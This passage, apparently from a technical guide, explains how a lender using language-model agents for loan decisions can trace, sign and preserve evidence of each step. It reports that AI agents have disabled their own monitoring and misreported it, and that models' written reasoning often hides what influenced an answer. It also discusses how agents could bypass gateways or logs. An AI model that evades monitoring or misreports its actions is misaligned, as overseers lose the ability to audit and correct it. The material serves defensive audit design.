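| AWS Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | No automatic move to a new model | 6 months or 45 days before retirement, depending on the model |

None of these notice periods is as long as the seven months between the decline and the applicant's complaint. Even with six months' notice, a supplier could announce a model's retirement the day after the decline and shut the model down before the complaint arrived. Suppliers can also give less notice than their policies provide for. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later, although it promises six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter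 period.

Anthropic's 60 days is short, but the company also publishes an earliest retirement date for most current models. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will not retire before 9 November 2027. A lender can use these dates to choose a model that is likely to outlast most complaints. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again, but this gives customers no right to use them.

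Keeping an old model available for replays can be difficult. On Bedrock, once AWS has announced a model's retirement, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A lender that used a newer model for daily work and needed the old one only for disputes could lose it well before the official retirement date. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with its base model.

Suppliers also withdraw features that help with record-keeping. OpenAI let customers store prompts on its servers and refer to them in requests, but scheduled this feature to end on 30 November 2026. A lender that had logged only the reference, not the text, would have needed to export its prompts before then. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks `system_fingerprint` as deprecated. This reply field represented OpenAI's server configuration, and customers could watch it for changes. Anthropic removed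 the temperature setting and two related ones from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperature values either. The lender should record that it could not control these settings, because a blank field could also mean someone forgot to fill it in.

### Contract terms

The standard policies leave several gaps that a contract can close. The lender could ask the supplier to:

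- return the exact model version with every reply, including after any rerouting;
- give notice of changes to weights, filters, routing and sampling, not only of retirements;
- report bugs that affected outputs, with their start and end times;
- keep the old and new versions available side by side long enough for the lender to compare them;
- keep its records of the lender's calls for an agreed period and release them in a dispute;
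- provide access to a retired model for as long as applicants can contest decisions.

The last request has some precedent. OpenAI says that developers may sometimes be able to reserve computing capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows customers to make private arrangements with a model's developer. Both are likely to be expensive. A small lender may have to accept standard terms, although Article 25(4) of the AI Act gives it some bargaining power. The lender also can't tell from a contract whether the supplier is keeping to it, so it needs tests whether or not it negotiates its own terms.

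### Noticing a change

The most direct test is to send the language model a fixed set of payslips with known incomes. The lender can invent them to avoid sending real customers' data, and should run them with the same prompt, settings and code as real applications. A larger set makes a change easier to detect. If the model normally misreads 2 per cent of payslips, the lender would usually see no errors in a set of 20. If that rate tripled, it would see about one, which could easily happen without a change. In a set of 200, it would expect four errors at the normal rate and 12 at the tripled rate. Without a change, 12 or more errors would occur in only about one run in a thousand.

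The frequency of testing also matters. With a monthly test, up to 60,000 applications could be processed between the last good result and the first bad one. A daily test would reduce that maximum to 2,000.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that looks for any change in the model, whatever the task. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. The test sends the letter "x", requests one token and repeats this several times. It averages the log probability of each candidate token and compares the averages with those from an earlier batch. Because the values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, the test repeatedly mixes the two batches, splits them at random and checks how often the difference is as large as the original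 one. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Their test separated altered models from originals somewhat better than a set of 100 algebra questions did, but the margin of error was wide enough that the two may be equally good. At GPT-4.1's prices, running their test every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. They then checked 189 real services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Nine of these were at Fireworks, on 14 services.

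The test needs log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the services on a large model marketplace returned. GPT-6 Astra does not provide them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for a low-cost method that an ordinary user could apply without access to the model's internals. If the lender gets its model through a reseller, it also has to consider whether the reseller is supplying the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem.

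A one-letter prompt cannot show whether payslips are affected. It may raise an alarm over new server hardware that doesn't change any income figure, and it would miss a fault in how the supplier processes images. The lender could send the prompt every hour if the supplier allows it, and send the 200 payslips once a day and after every alarm. If the payslip test fails, the lender should register a new release even if the supplier's model name has not changed. It can then use the times of the last passed and first failed payslip tests to list the applications to recheck.

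## Recording decisions and actions as they happen

A release identifier shows which model and configuration the lender had approved, and the stored files show what data the lender held. To find out what happened to one applicant, an investigator also needs a record of the events that connect that model and configuration to that data. The lender's software has to record these events while it handles the application, because nobody can recover a discarded prompt or what an officer's screen showed seven months later.

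### Building the trace

The lender's intake software creates an identifier when the application arrives and passes it to every other program involved. Each program records this shared identifier with every event it logs, along with a separate identifier for the event and the identifier of the event that caused it. The shared identifier groups the events, and the causal links put them in order even if the clocks on different machines are out of sync.

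A routine declined application produces these 12 events:

| No. | Event | Caused by | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application arrives | – | The form and the uploaded payslip |
| 2 | Software converts the payslip | 1 | The text or image prepared for the language model |
| 3 | Software searches the income guide | 2 | The query, the passages found and the passages used |
| 4 | The language model reads the payslip | 2, 3 | The full prompt and reply, and the model name returned |
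| 5 | Software checks the income figure and hands the case to the agent | 4 | The figure, the result of the check and the agent's instructions |
| 6 | The agent's language model chooses to request a credit file | 5 | The prompt, the reply and the tools on offer |
| 7 | The agent sends the request to the bureau | 6 | The exact request and the permission used |
| 8 | The credit file arrives | 7 | The complete file |
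| 9 | The scoring model computes the score | 5, 8 | The input values, the score and the release |
| 10 | Software proposes a decline | 9 | The minimum score and the rule applied |
| 11 | The loan officer reviews the case | 10 | What the officer saw, did and decided |
| 12 | Software sends the letter | 11 | The letter as sent |

Event 9 has two causes, but some tracing tools give each operation one parent and treat links to any other causes as optional. If the lender recorded only the credit file as the parent, the trace would not show that the income figure from event 5 went into the score. An investigator working backwards would still reach event 5 through the credit file, but only as the step that led to the request for that file.

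If the bureau does not answer and the agent tries again, the trace should record each attempt as a separate event, because both requests may have reached the bureau and returned different files. A refusal also needs an event, stating whether the model, a supplier's filter or one of the lender's own rules stopped the request. If the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the trace should include the exact instructions it passed on, since the second agent may never receive the original ones. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is best placed to keep the identifiers consistent, because no single agent has access to the whole task.

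The identifier is easiest to lose at event 11, because the officer may open the case the next morning in a different program, after the tracing tool has closed the trace. The lender should therefore also write the application number into every event, since the officer's program already uses it.

### One event, field by field

The lender's record of event 4, the call to the language model, might look like this:

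| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `schema` | `event-v2` | Shows later readers which field definitions applied |
| `application_id` | `A-48213` | Connects the event to the loan across all programs |
| `trace_id` | `7c1e90` | Identifies one automated run; a second run of the same application gets a new value |
| `event_id` | `A-48213-04` | Lets other events refer to this one |
| `caused_by` | `A-48213-02`, `A-48213-03` | Leads back to the converted payslip and the guide passages |
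| `type` | `model_call` | Lets an investigator find all events of one kind |
| `started`, `ended` | 14 March 2028, 09:26:41.3 and 09:26:44.1 UTC | Allows comparison with the supplier's changelog and call records |
| `attempt` | `1` | Separates the first try from any retries |
| `actor` | `payslip-service` | Names the program that made the call |
| `authority` | `P-14` | Points to the program's standing permission and the manager who approved it |
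| `release` | `payslip-31` | Leads to the prompt template, settings and code |
| `model_requested`, `model_returned` | `reader-5`, `reader-5-0120` | Can reveal rerouting, and gives the exact version if the supplier returns it |
| `supplier_ref` | `resp-90af` | Lets the supplier find its own record of the call |
| `input` | Location and hash of the complete prompt, including the payslip | Shows what the model received |
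| `output` | Location and hash of the complete reply | Shows what the model returned |
| `status` | `completed` | Distinguishes a full reply from a refusal, a timeout or a reply that stopped halfway |
| `recorded_by` | `gateway-2` | Shows which system wrote the record, and so what it was able to observe |

The lender should record the model's whole reply in the `output` field. Suppose the model correctly listed both monthly and annual pay, but the lender's code extracted the wrong one. A log with only the extracted figure would make it look as if the model had misread the pay.

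The prompt and reply are kept in separate storage, where the lender can restrict access more tightly. To secure agents, Google recommends recording inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, and warns that the logs themselves become a target for attackers. OpenAI has proposed a simpler ledger that would let users check what an agent had done on their behalf without approving every step.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

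OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for tracing how software runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation that includes its own identifier and its parent span's. The project's conventions for generative AI standardise field names, so the lender could search events from several suppliers' software with one query.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the model requested, the model that generated the response, the response's identifier, the sampling settings and the reason generation stopped. It also covers document searches and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an agent's identifier, name and version. About half the fields in the lender's record have a direct equivalent in these conventions or in ordinary spans.

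The conventions are unfinished. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.40 added document searches, and in May 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status with no public date for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. Existing recording software should keep using the older field names unless the customer opts in to the new ones. Two of the lender's programs could therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss events stored under the other.

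A trace that follows the conventions can still give an auditor very little information. Only the operation type and the provider's name are mandatory for every model call. The provider's name may be wrong, because many platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format while running another company's model. The conventions only recommend recording the name of the model that replied.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results, because they are often large and may contain personal data. With that default, the lender's record of event 7 would show that the agent ran a tool, but not whose credit file it requested. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, as the lender's record does. The conventions list a common format for that reference as future work. The record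 of a document search should contain at least each document's identifier and relevance score. These would show that a paragraph on overtime ranked first, but not what the paragraph contained that day.

The agent fields identify the agent but not the person who gave it permission or approved its action. The lender has to add its own `authority` field and all the fields that describe the officer's review.

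Suppliers are making basic trace collection easier. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes a fuller audit feed, in which each user request produces a tree of spans containing the prompt, model calls and tool executions. Customers still have to check what is switched on, since tracing is off by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

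### Developer logs and evidence records

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) sharply distinguishes logs from evidence. Developers write logs to help them find faults, and each part of a program records whatever its author thought useful. An evidence record is for an auditor, regulator or investigator, who may read it much later and with access to only part of the system. Tallam argues that labelling a log stream "compliance" does not turn it into evidence.

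In the proposed design, one central component decides whether an agent may take an action. Four kinds of existing system then carry out the decision: the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data store. Tallam calls these five parts "planes". Every decision produces one record with the same six elements, which for the lender's request to the bureau might be:

- the chain of delegation, from the lender's loan service to the agent;
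- the decision, such as "allow, for this applicant only";
- the policy rules behind it, such as one credit file per open application;
- a report from each of the four systems on whether it carried out its part;
- identifiers that link the record to the events before and after it;
- a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes.

The fixed schema lets an investigator compare thousands of requests. It also records interventions that a log of outcomes would omit. The central component can allow or refuse an action, but it can also narrow the agent's permissions, alter the request or pass the case to a person. If the agent asked for five years of credit history and the component cut this to two, a log of outcomes would show only a two-year file.

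The order of steps makes it possible to check whether a record is complete. The central component opens a provisional record when it makes its decision, and each other system then adds a signed report of what it did. If the data store never reports back, the record has a visible gap, whereas in an ordinary log a missing line looks the same as an action that never took place. Tallam also requires each record to identify the related ones, so an investigator with only some of them can tell which others to request. The design chains the records together so that deleting one breaks the chain and reveals the deletion.

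The design has two limits in the loan case. It records only actions that pass through the central component, so an agent with another route to the bureau could use it without leaving a record. It also governs only what agents do and doesn't check how well a model reads a payslip. The income figure could be wrong by half even if a perfect evidence record showed that the agent had permission to fetch the credit file, so the lender would still have to store the prompt and the reply.

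The evidence for the design is preliminary. Tallam built the core of the policy component and tested on 1,000 synthetic workflows, without a live agent, whether partial records could support a reconstruction. The account of that test is also inconsistent. The formal definition requires the range of possible actions to narrow as more records become available, but Tallam reports that the reconstruction never shrank. The distinction between logs and evidence is still useful, and a lender can adopt the fixed schema and the provisional record without building all five parts.

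### On whose authority the agent acted

If the agent logged in to the bureau with an officer's password, the bureau's records would name the officer, and nobody could later tell whether the officer or the agent had made the request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, reports that people commonly share credentials with agents this way. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A permanent access key is little better than a shared password, since anyone who obtains the key can use it.

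OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access without a password, can record both parties. The software receives a token, a digital pass that can state what it may do and until when. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020) lets a program trade one token for another that names the person and the agent. Suppose an officer reviewing an application thinks the credit file is out of date and asks the agent for a new one:

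1. The officer signs in and receives a token in the officer's name.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential.
3. The agent sends both to the lender's authorisation server and asks for access to credit files.
4. The server checks that the officer may delegate this task and that the agent may perform it, then issues a new token.
5. The service that receives the new token checks it and logs both names with the request.

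The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "officer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "credit-agent" },
  "aud": "bureau-gateway",
  "scope": "credit-file:read",
  "exp": 1836639000
}
```

The `sub` (subject) claim names the officer on whose behalf the agent makes the request, and the `act` (actor) claim names the agent. The other three specify which service the token is for, what permission it grants and when it expires. Without `act`, the token would identify only the officer. If the agent passed the task to a second agent, the new token could name the second agent in `act` and the first in another `act` nested inside it. Under the standard, services use only the current actor when they decide on access, so the earlier names serve mainly as an audit trail.

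In the routine case, no officer has seen the application by event 7, so putting an officer's name in `sub` would create a false record. The token should name the lender's loan service, and the event should point to the standing permission and the manager who approved it.

Permissions should shrink as they pass along the chain. In Tallam's model, an agent's effective authority consists of the unexpired permissions that everyone in the chain holds. If the officer may read credit files and approve loans, and the agent may read credit files and draft letters, the agent acting for the officer may only read credit files.

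A valid token proves that the agent had permission, but not that the officer wanted this particular file. The scope in the example would let the agent read any applicant's file until the token expired. The lender can prevent this by including the application number in the token and having the gateway reject requests for any other applicant's file.

NIST has not yet settled how organisations should do this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, propose a project on identifying agents, linking them to specific users and logging their actions under their own identity. They list OAuth among the standards to consider but do not mention the `act` claim. They also ask, without answering, how agents can log "their actions and intent" verifiably and how to tie an action back to a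 human authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The lender can use OAuth now, but it has no NIST guideline to cite for its choice of fields.

### Making a human review prove something

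Many approval records contain a name, a time and the word "approved". Agent platforms can also link the approval to the exact request. In Anthropic's managed agents, for example, a confirmation event contains "allow" or "deny" and the identifier of the tool request it answers. The identifier shows which action the person approved when several were waiting, but not whether they read the request.

That doubt is reasonable, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send repeated login prompts until the victim taps "accept". An officer who spends all day confirming declines faces the same pressure, and the review then provides less protection than it appears to in the log.

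The lender's record of event 11 should therefore cover three things. The first is what the officer saw: the score, the proposed decision, the documents on screen and the documents the officer opened. The lender also needs to record the version of the review screen, or save an image of it, because the software may have hidden the payslip behind a link and the data alone would not show this.

The second is time. The software can log when the officer opened the case, how long each document was visible and when the officer was active. Short times are more informative than long ones. An officer who confirmed a decline after four seconds, without opening the payslip, cannot have compared it with the income figure. If a case stayed open for 40 minutes, the officer may have studied it closely or may have been away.

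Total review time is also worth checking. If 600 of the day's 2,000 applications lead to a proposed decline, and three officers each spend seven hours on reviews, they have about two minutes per case. The lender could then hardly claim that officers routinely recalculate applicants' incomes, even if its written procedure requires it.

The third is what changed. The record should contain the proposed decision, the officer's decision, the old and new values of any corrected figure, and the officer's reason. It should also show that the officer had the power to overturn the proposal. Agreement in a single case proves little, since the proposal may have been right, but a pattern across many cases is more revealing. If the language model misreads 2 per cent of payslips, about 100 of 5,000 reviewed cases would contain a wrong income. If officers corrected none of them, the review was not catching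 these errors.

The lender can test this by adding invented applications with known mistakes and counting how many the officers find. It can also ask officers to enter the income from the payslip before the screen shows the model's figure. Doing this for every case would be slow, but doing it for a random tenth would provide a regular independent check. Officers should know about the monitoring, because these records also contain personal data about them.

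### Why a model's written reasoning is not the reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is worth keeping because it can show that the agent misunderstood its instructions, or that it considered a plan and rejected it. Researchers can test whether the text also contains the factors that actually determined the answer, which matters if the lender wants to file it as the reason for a decision.

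In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned a known influence on their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer, and selected the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent, so anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have missed the hint's influence most of the time.

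The loan predictions that AlMarri and colleagues tested and the misread script in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment suggest the same conclusion, although both concern explanations that researchers requested rather than reasoning the model wrote before answering.

These results are enough to rule out treating written reasoning as proof, but they do not give an error rate for the lender's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are long out of date, and a model could use the hints without writing anything down. A model that has to work through a long calculation may depend more on the text it writes.

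The model's reasoning text is more useful for identifying a possible problem than for ruling one out. If the agent's model wrote that it had doubts about an applicant because of their surname, the lender would have to investigate at once. But the surname could have influenced the result even if the text never mentioned it. In the event record, the lender should keep this text separate from the rule that triggered the decline and the officer's own reason, and note whether the supplier returned the full reasoning or only a summary.

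### Recording everything or a sample

Engineers often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A 10 per cent sample is usually enough to show that the language model has become slower or fails more often, but it would leave a 90 per cent chance that this applicant's trace was not kept. Sampling each event separately would be worse, because almost no trace would be complete.

Choosing which traces to keep is difficult at the start of a loan application, when nobody knows the outcome. OpenTelemetry recommends that recording software supply certain fields as soon as a model call begins, so that a sampling rule can use them. These include the operation type, the requested model and the server's address, none of which shows whether the lender will decline the loan.

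The lender could instead hold each trace until the decision and then discard those of accepted applicants, but it would lose evidence it may need later. An accepted customer could complain that the loan was unaffordable, and a rejected one could allege that the lender treated similar applicants better. If the lender discovered that the model misread one payslip format, it could not find the accepted applications affected by the error.

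This lender can afford to record everything. If each application takes up 2 megabytes, mostly for the payslip and the credit file, a year of applications comes to about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Protecting the personal data in those records and eventually deleting it is a greater burden than storing it.

A company that handles a billion autocomplete suggestions a day could instead keep full records of any action that affects a person's rights or money, or that changes an official record, and sample the rest. OpenTelemetry's conventions partly support this split by letting customers add their own code to store prompts and replies, and by recommending that this code run even for traces the sampler drops. The stored content would need its own copy of the application number, or nobody could connect it to a case afterwards.

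### Capture inside the agent or at a gateway

The lender can record events in the agent's own software or at a gateway, a server that every request from the agent has to pass through.

| | Inside the agent | At a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Plans, rejected options, document searches within the program, and the cause of each step | Requests that leave the agent and the replies that come back |
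| Misses | Whatever its developers did not think to record | Work inside the agent, unless the agent sends the details along |
| If the agent is faulty or compromised | It may write false records or none | The gateway still records traffic that passes through it |
| Main upkeep | Changes whenever the agent's framework changes | Blocking every other route |

Capture inside the agent gives the richer record but takes continuing work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers find suitable places in the agent's framework to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. Repeating this for each framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the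 work while engineers review the plan and the code.

A gateway is harder for the agent to evade, provided it is the agent's only route to outside systems. The lender can arrange this by storing the bureau's access credentials only on the gateway and blocking direct connections from the agent's machine. The gateway can also refuse a request that lacks an application number, whereas the agent's own log could only show that the number was missing. However, the gateway would not record event 3 if the search ran inside the lender's program, and its records could not show why the agent made a request. It also adds a component that can fail, so the lender has to decide whether to stop processing loans while the gateway cannot write records.

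A third option records activity from the operating system. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of such a tool. It captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. This could help the lender with old software that nobody wants to modify, but the developers would still have to add details such as the standing permission or the release identifier.

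The lender has good reason to use both the agent's log and the gateway's for a credit decision, and to compare them daily. If the gateway recorded two requests to the bureau and the agent's log contains only one, the agent probably retried without recording it. If the agent's log contains a request that is missing from the gateway's, either the request failed before it left the agent or the agent sent it by another route.

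## Protecting the records and deciding how long to keep them

Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's is of little use if somebody can change both afterwards. An attacker might want to hide a break-in, an engineer might want to hide a mistake, and a manager might want to improve the record after an applicant complains. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have weakened monitoring and misreported it, so the lender must write its records where no agent can alter them.

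### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new records but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted before a set date. The lender can let its payslip service only add records, and keep the store in an account that the loan system's engineers cannot administer. A faulty agent then cannot change its earlier records. But somebody still administers the store, and an outsider has to trust that person. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for agent records, makes this point about any log the operator runs itself, which "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

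A hash chain makes changes detectable. The lender numbers its events and computes a hash for each one from its record and the previous event's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the record of event number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting hash. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. With SHA-256, a common hash function, every hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the record.

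Suppose the officer confirmed the decline without opening the payslip. After the complaint, an employee changes "payslip opened: no" to "payslip opened: yes". The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| Event | Record | Hash stored on the day | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,870 | A credit file arrives for another applicant | `5b02` | `5b02` |
| 13,871 | The officer confirms the decline | `c41e` | `97d3` |
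| 13,872 | Software scores another application | `08fa` | `e6b1` |
| 13,873 | Software sends a letter | `d77c` | `1a40` |

The recomputed hash of event 13,871 doesn't match the stored one. If the employee overwrites the stored hash too, event 13,872 fails the check, because its hash was computed from the old one. Deleting, inserting or moving a record inside the chain also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a checking program that finds the first break and identifies whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record or changed content.

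Harmless changes can also break the chain. For example, a database upgrade that reorders a record's fields changes the hash even when the meaning stays the same. The lender should therefore keep the exact bytes it hashed, or use a format that always writes the same record identically.

A hash chain on its own has two weaknesses. Nothing follows the last event, so someone can edit or remove it without breaking a link. Also, an employee who can overwrite one hash can probably overwrite them all. Seven months after the decline, the hashes of about five million later events depend on event 13,871, but an ordinary computer could recompute them in minutes. The chain would then be consistent but contain a false record. The change can be detected only if someone outside the lender holds a hash from before it was made.

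### Proving one event among 24,000

The lender could give an auditor the last hash of each day. But to check the officer's review against that hash, the auditor would need all 10,129 records that followed the review that day, most of them about other applicants.

A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each of the day's 24,000 records, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 12,000 hashes. It repeats this until one hash is left, called the root, which changes if any record changes.

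To prove that the officer's review belongs to the day's log, the lender supplies that record and, for each level of the tree, the hash it was paired with on the way up. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. A tree of 24,000 records takes 15 rounds of pairing to reach the root, because 24,000 is between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768). The proof needs about 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes, and contains no other applicant's record.

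Proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB. The lender would take about nine years to produce that many events.

A Merkle tree can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on this property. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log fails to supply that proof, the failure is evidence that it did not work correctly. The lender could do something similar by printing the hash of the officer's decision record in the decline letter. The applicant would then have a small piece of evidence, which the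 lender could not alter.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

Anyone can compute a root, so the lender signs the root with a private key that no one else has. Others check the signature with the matching public key. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes such records for research. In its design, a server signs the first link of each chain, together with the session's identity and start time, and later signs the last link. A signature makes it hard for the lender to disown a log, but the lender can still sign a different log later and backdate it.

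To close that gap, the lender sends the root to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. An internet standard, RFC 3161, defines the format. The authority receives only the 32-byte root, and its reply proves that the root existed by that time. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate.

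However, an authority will stamp whatever it receives. The lender could have two versions of the same day's log stamped on the same night and decide later which one to show. It therefore also needs outside parties who keep the first root they receive for each day and object to a second. Its nightly routine could be:

1. Build the Merkle tree for the day's events.
2. Hash its root together with the previous day's result, so that a missing day breaks the sequence.
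3. Sign the new result.
4. Get a timestamp for it.
5. Send a copy to the auditor and the credit bureau.

This gives the lender an outside checkpoint, a hash of the log as it stood at a known time. In October 2028, an investigator could recompute the checkpoint for 14 March and compare it with the bureau's copy. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the log since that night. A change made before the first checkpoint would go undetected, so the lender may prefer to create a checkpoint every hour, each covering about 1,000 events.

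Signatures can also become less secure over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. A lender that keeps records for years should note which algorithm each signature and timestamp uses. Before an old method becomes unsafe, the lender can have the root, the old signature and the old timestamp timestamped together using a newer one. The bureau's copy of the root remains useful even if someone learns to forge the lender's signature.

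### An intact log can be false or incomplete

These methods protect a record after the lender has written it. They cannot prove that the record was true when it was written, or that the lender recorded every event. If the payslip service wrote €2,100 when the language model's reply contained €3,100, the chain would preserve the wrong figure.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can pass its check even when the log it protects is false. They added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They then made the harness falsify its log in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed its check every time. Omissions also happened without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, because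 it rejected some replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

This makes it harder to show that an agent never broke a rule than to show that it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows formally that one authenticated action, together with a complete list of permissions, can prove a violation. To prove that no violation occurred, an organisation needs independent records that would have revealed one. At the lender, one logged request for the credit file of someone who never applied for a loan would be enough to prove a violation. A log with no such request proves much less, because the agent might have made one that the log omits.

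Sequence numbers help reveal missing records. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating agents, places an independent recorder at each point an agent must pass through to act, such as a model call or a tool call, and numbers the entries on each channel separately. If the lender's gateway numbers its requests to the bureau and the log jumps from 1,406 to 1,408, a record is missing. The gateway has to assign the number before it forwards the request. If the agent's own software assigned the numbers, it could omit an event without leaving a gap. Requests that bypass the gateway also leave no gap.

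The lender can also compare the agent's log with a record that the agent's software did not write. Dai and colleagues tested this by logging the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. On runs driven by GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Reading the log alone was much less effective. In a separate set of 115 altered records, a majority vote of three people per record identified 37 per cent, and a Claude model identified 49 per cent.

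The experiment used only coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the rates may not apply to loans. When the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the harness's log received it, the log of model traffic contained the same false result. They detected the change only because a second recorder had stored the test program's exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded. The lender faces the same problem if its software garbles a payslip during conversion. The gateway's copy of the prompt will match the prompt itself, so only the original upload will reveal the error.

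Records held outside the lender are even stronger evidence, because the lender cannot rewrite them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their log byte for byte. The lender could likewise compare its own log with its model supplier's records, if the supplier keeps copies and agrees to release them.

The credit bureau can confirm how many files it sent, when it sent them and, if both sides hash the same bytes, whether the lender's copy is identical. The bureau's monthly invoice is also a rough check. If it bills for 60,200 files and the lender's log contains 60,000 requests, the difference needs an explanation. If the applicant agrees to provide a bank statement, the lender can use it to check whether a payslip figure is true, since the salary payment should match the net pay. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a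 bureau can hold incorrect data and an applicant may have several accounts. The lender should check its totals routinely, while both sides still have their logs.

### Agent Flight Recorder and the case for a blockchain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines most of these methods in a prototype and measures their overhead. For each action, the prototype records what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the code versions and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model suppliers may forbid customers from logging it.

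The prototype chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous result and publishes the new hash on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to change because many computers hold copies. The operator keeps the events themselves.

The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

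| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain detected all changes except those to the last event. A second version of the log is internally consistent, so the checker needs a hash kept outside the log to detect it. These results largely follow from the mathematics and confirm that the software works as designed, but they do not show how often it would catch a real attacker. An attacker could also suppress an event before the recorder received it, and the system's stated goals explicitly exclude completeness.

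The measurements of overhead are more informative. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At the lender's volume, recording every event would take just over a second of computing a day and about 4.5 GB of storage a year. The workloads were mostly synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding agents and found a similar pattern. Structured records were also easier to search. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the dedicated field returned just the relevant one.

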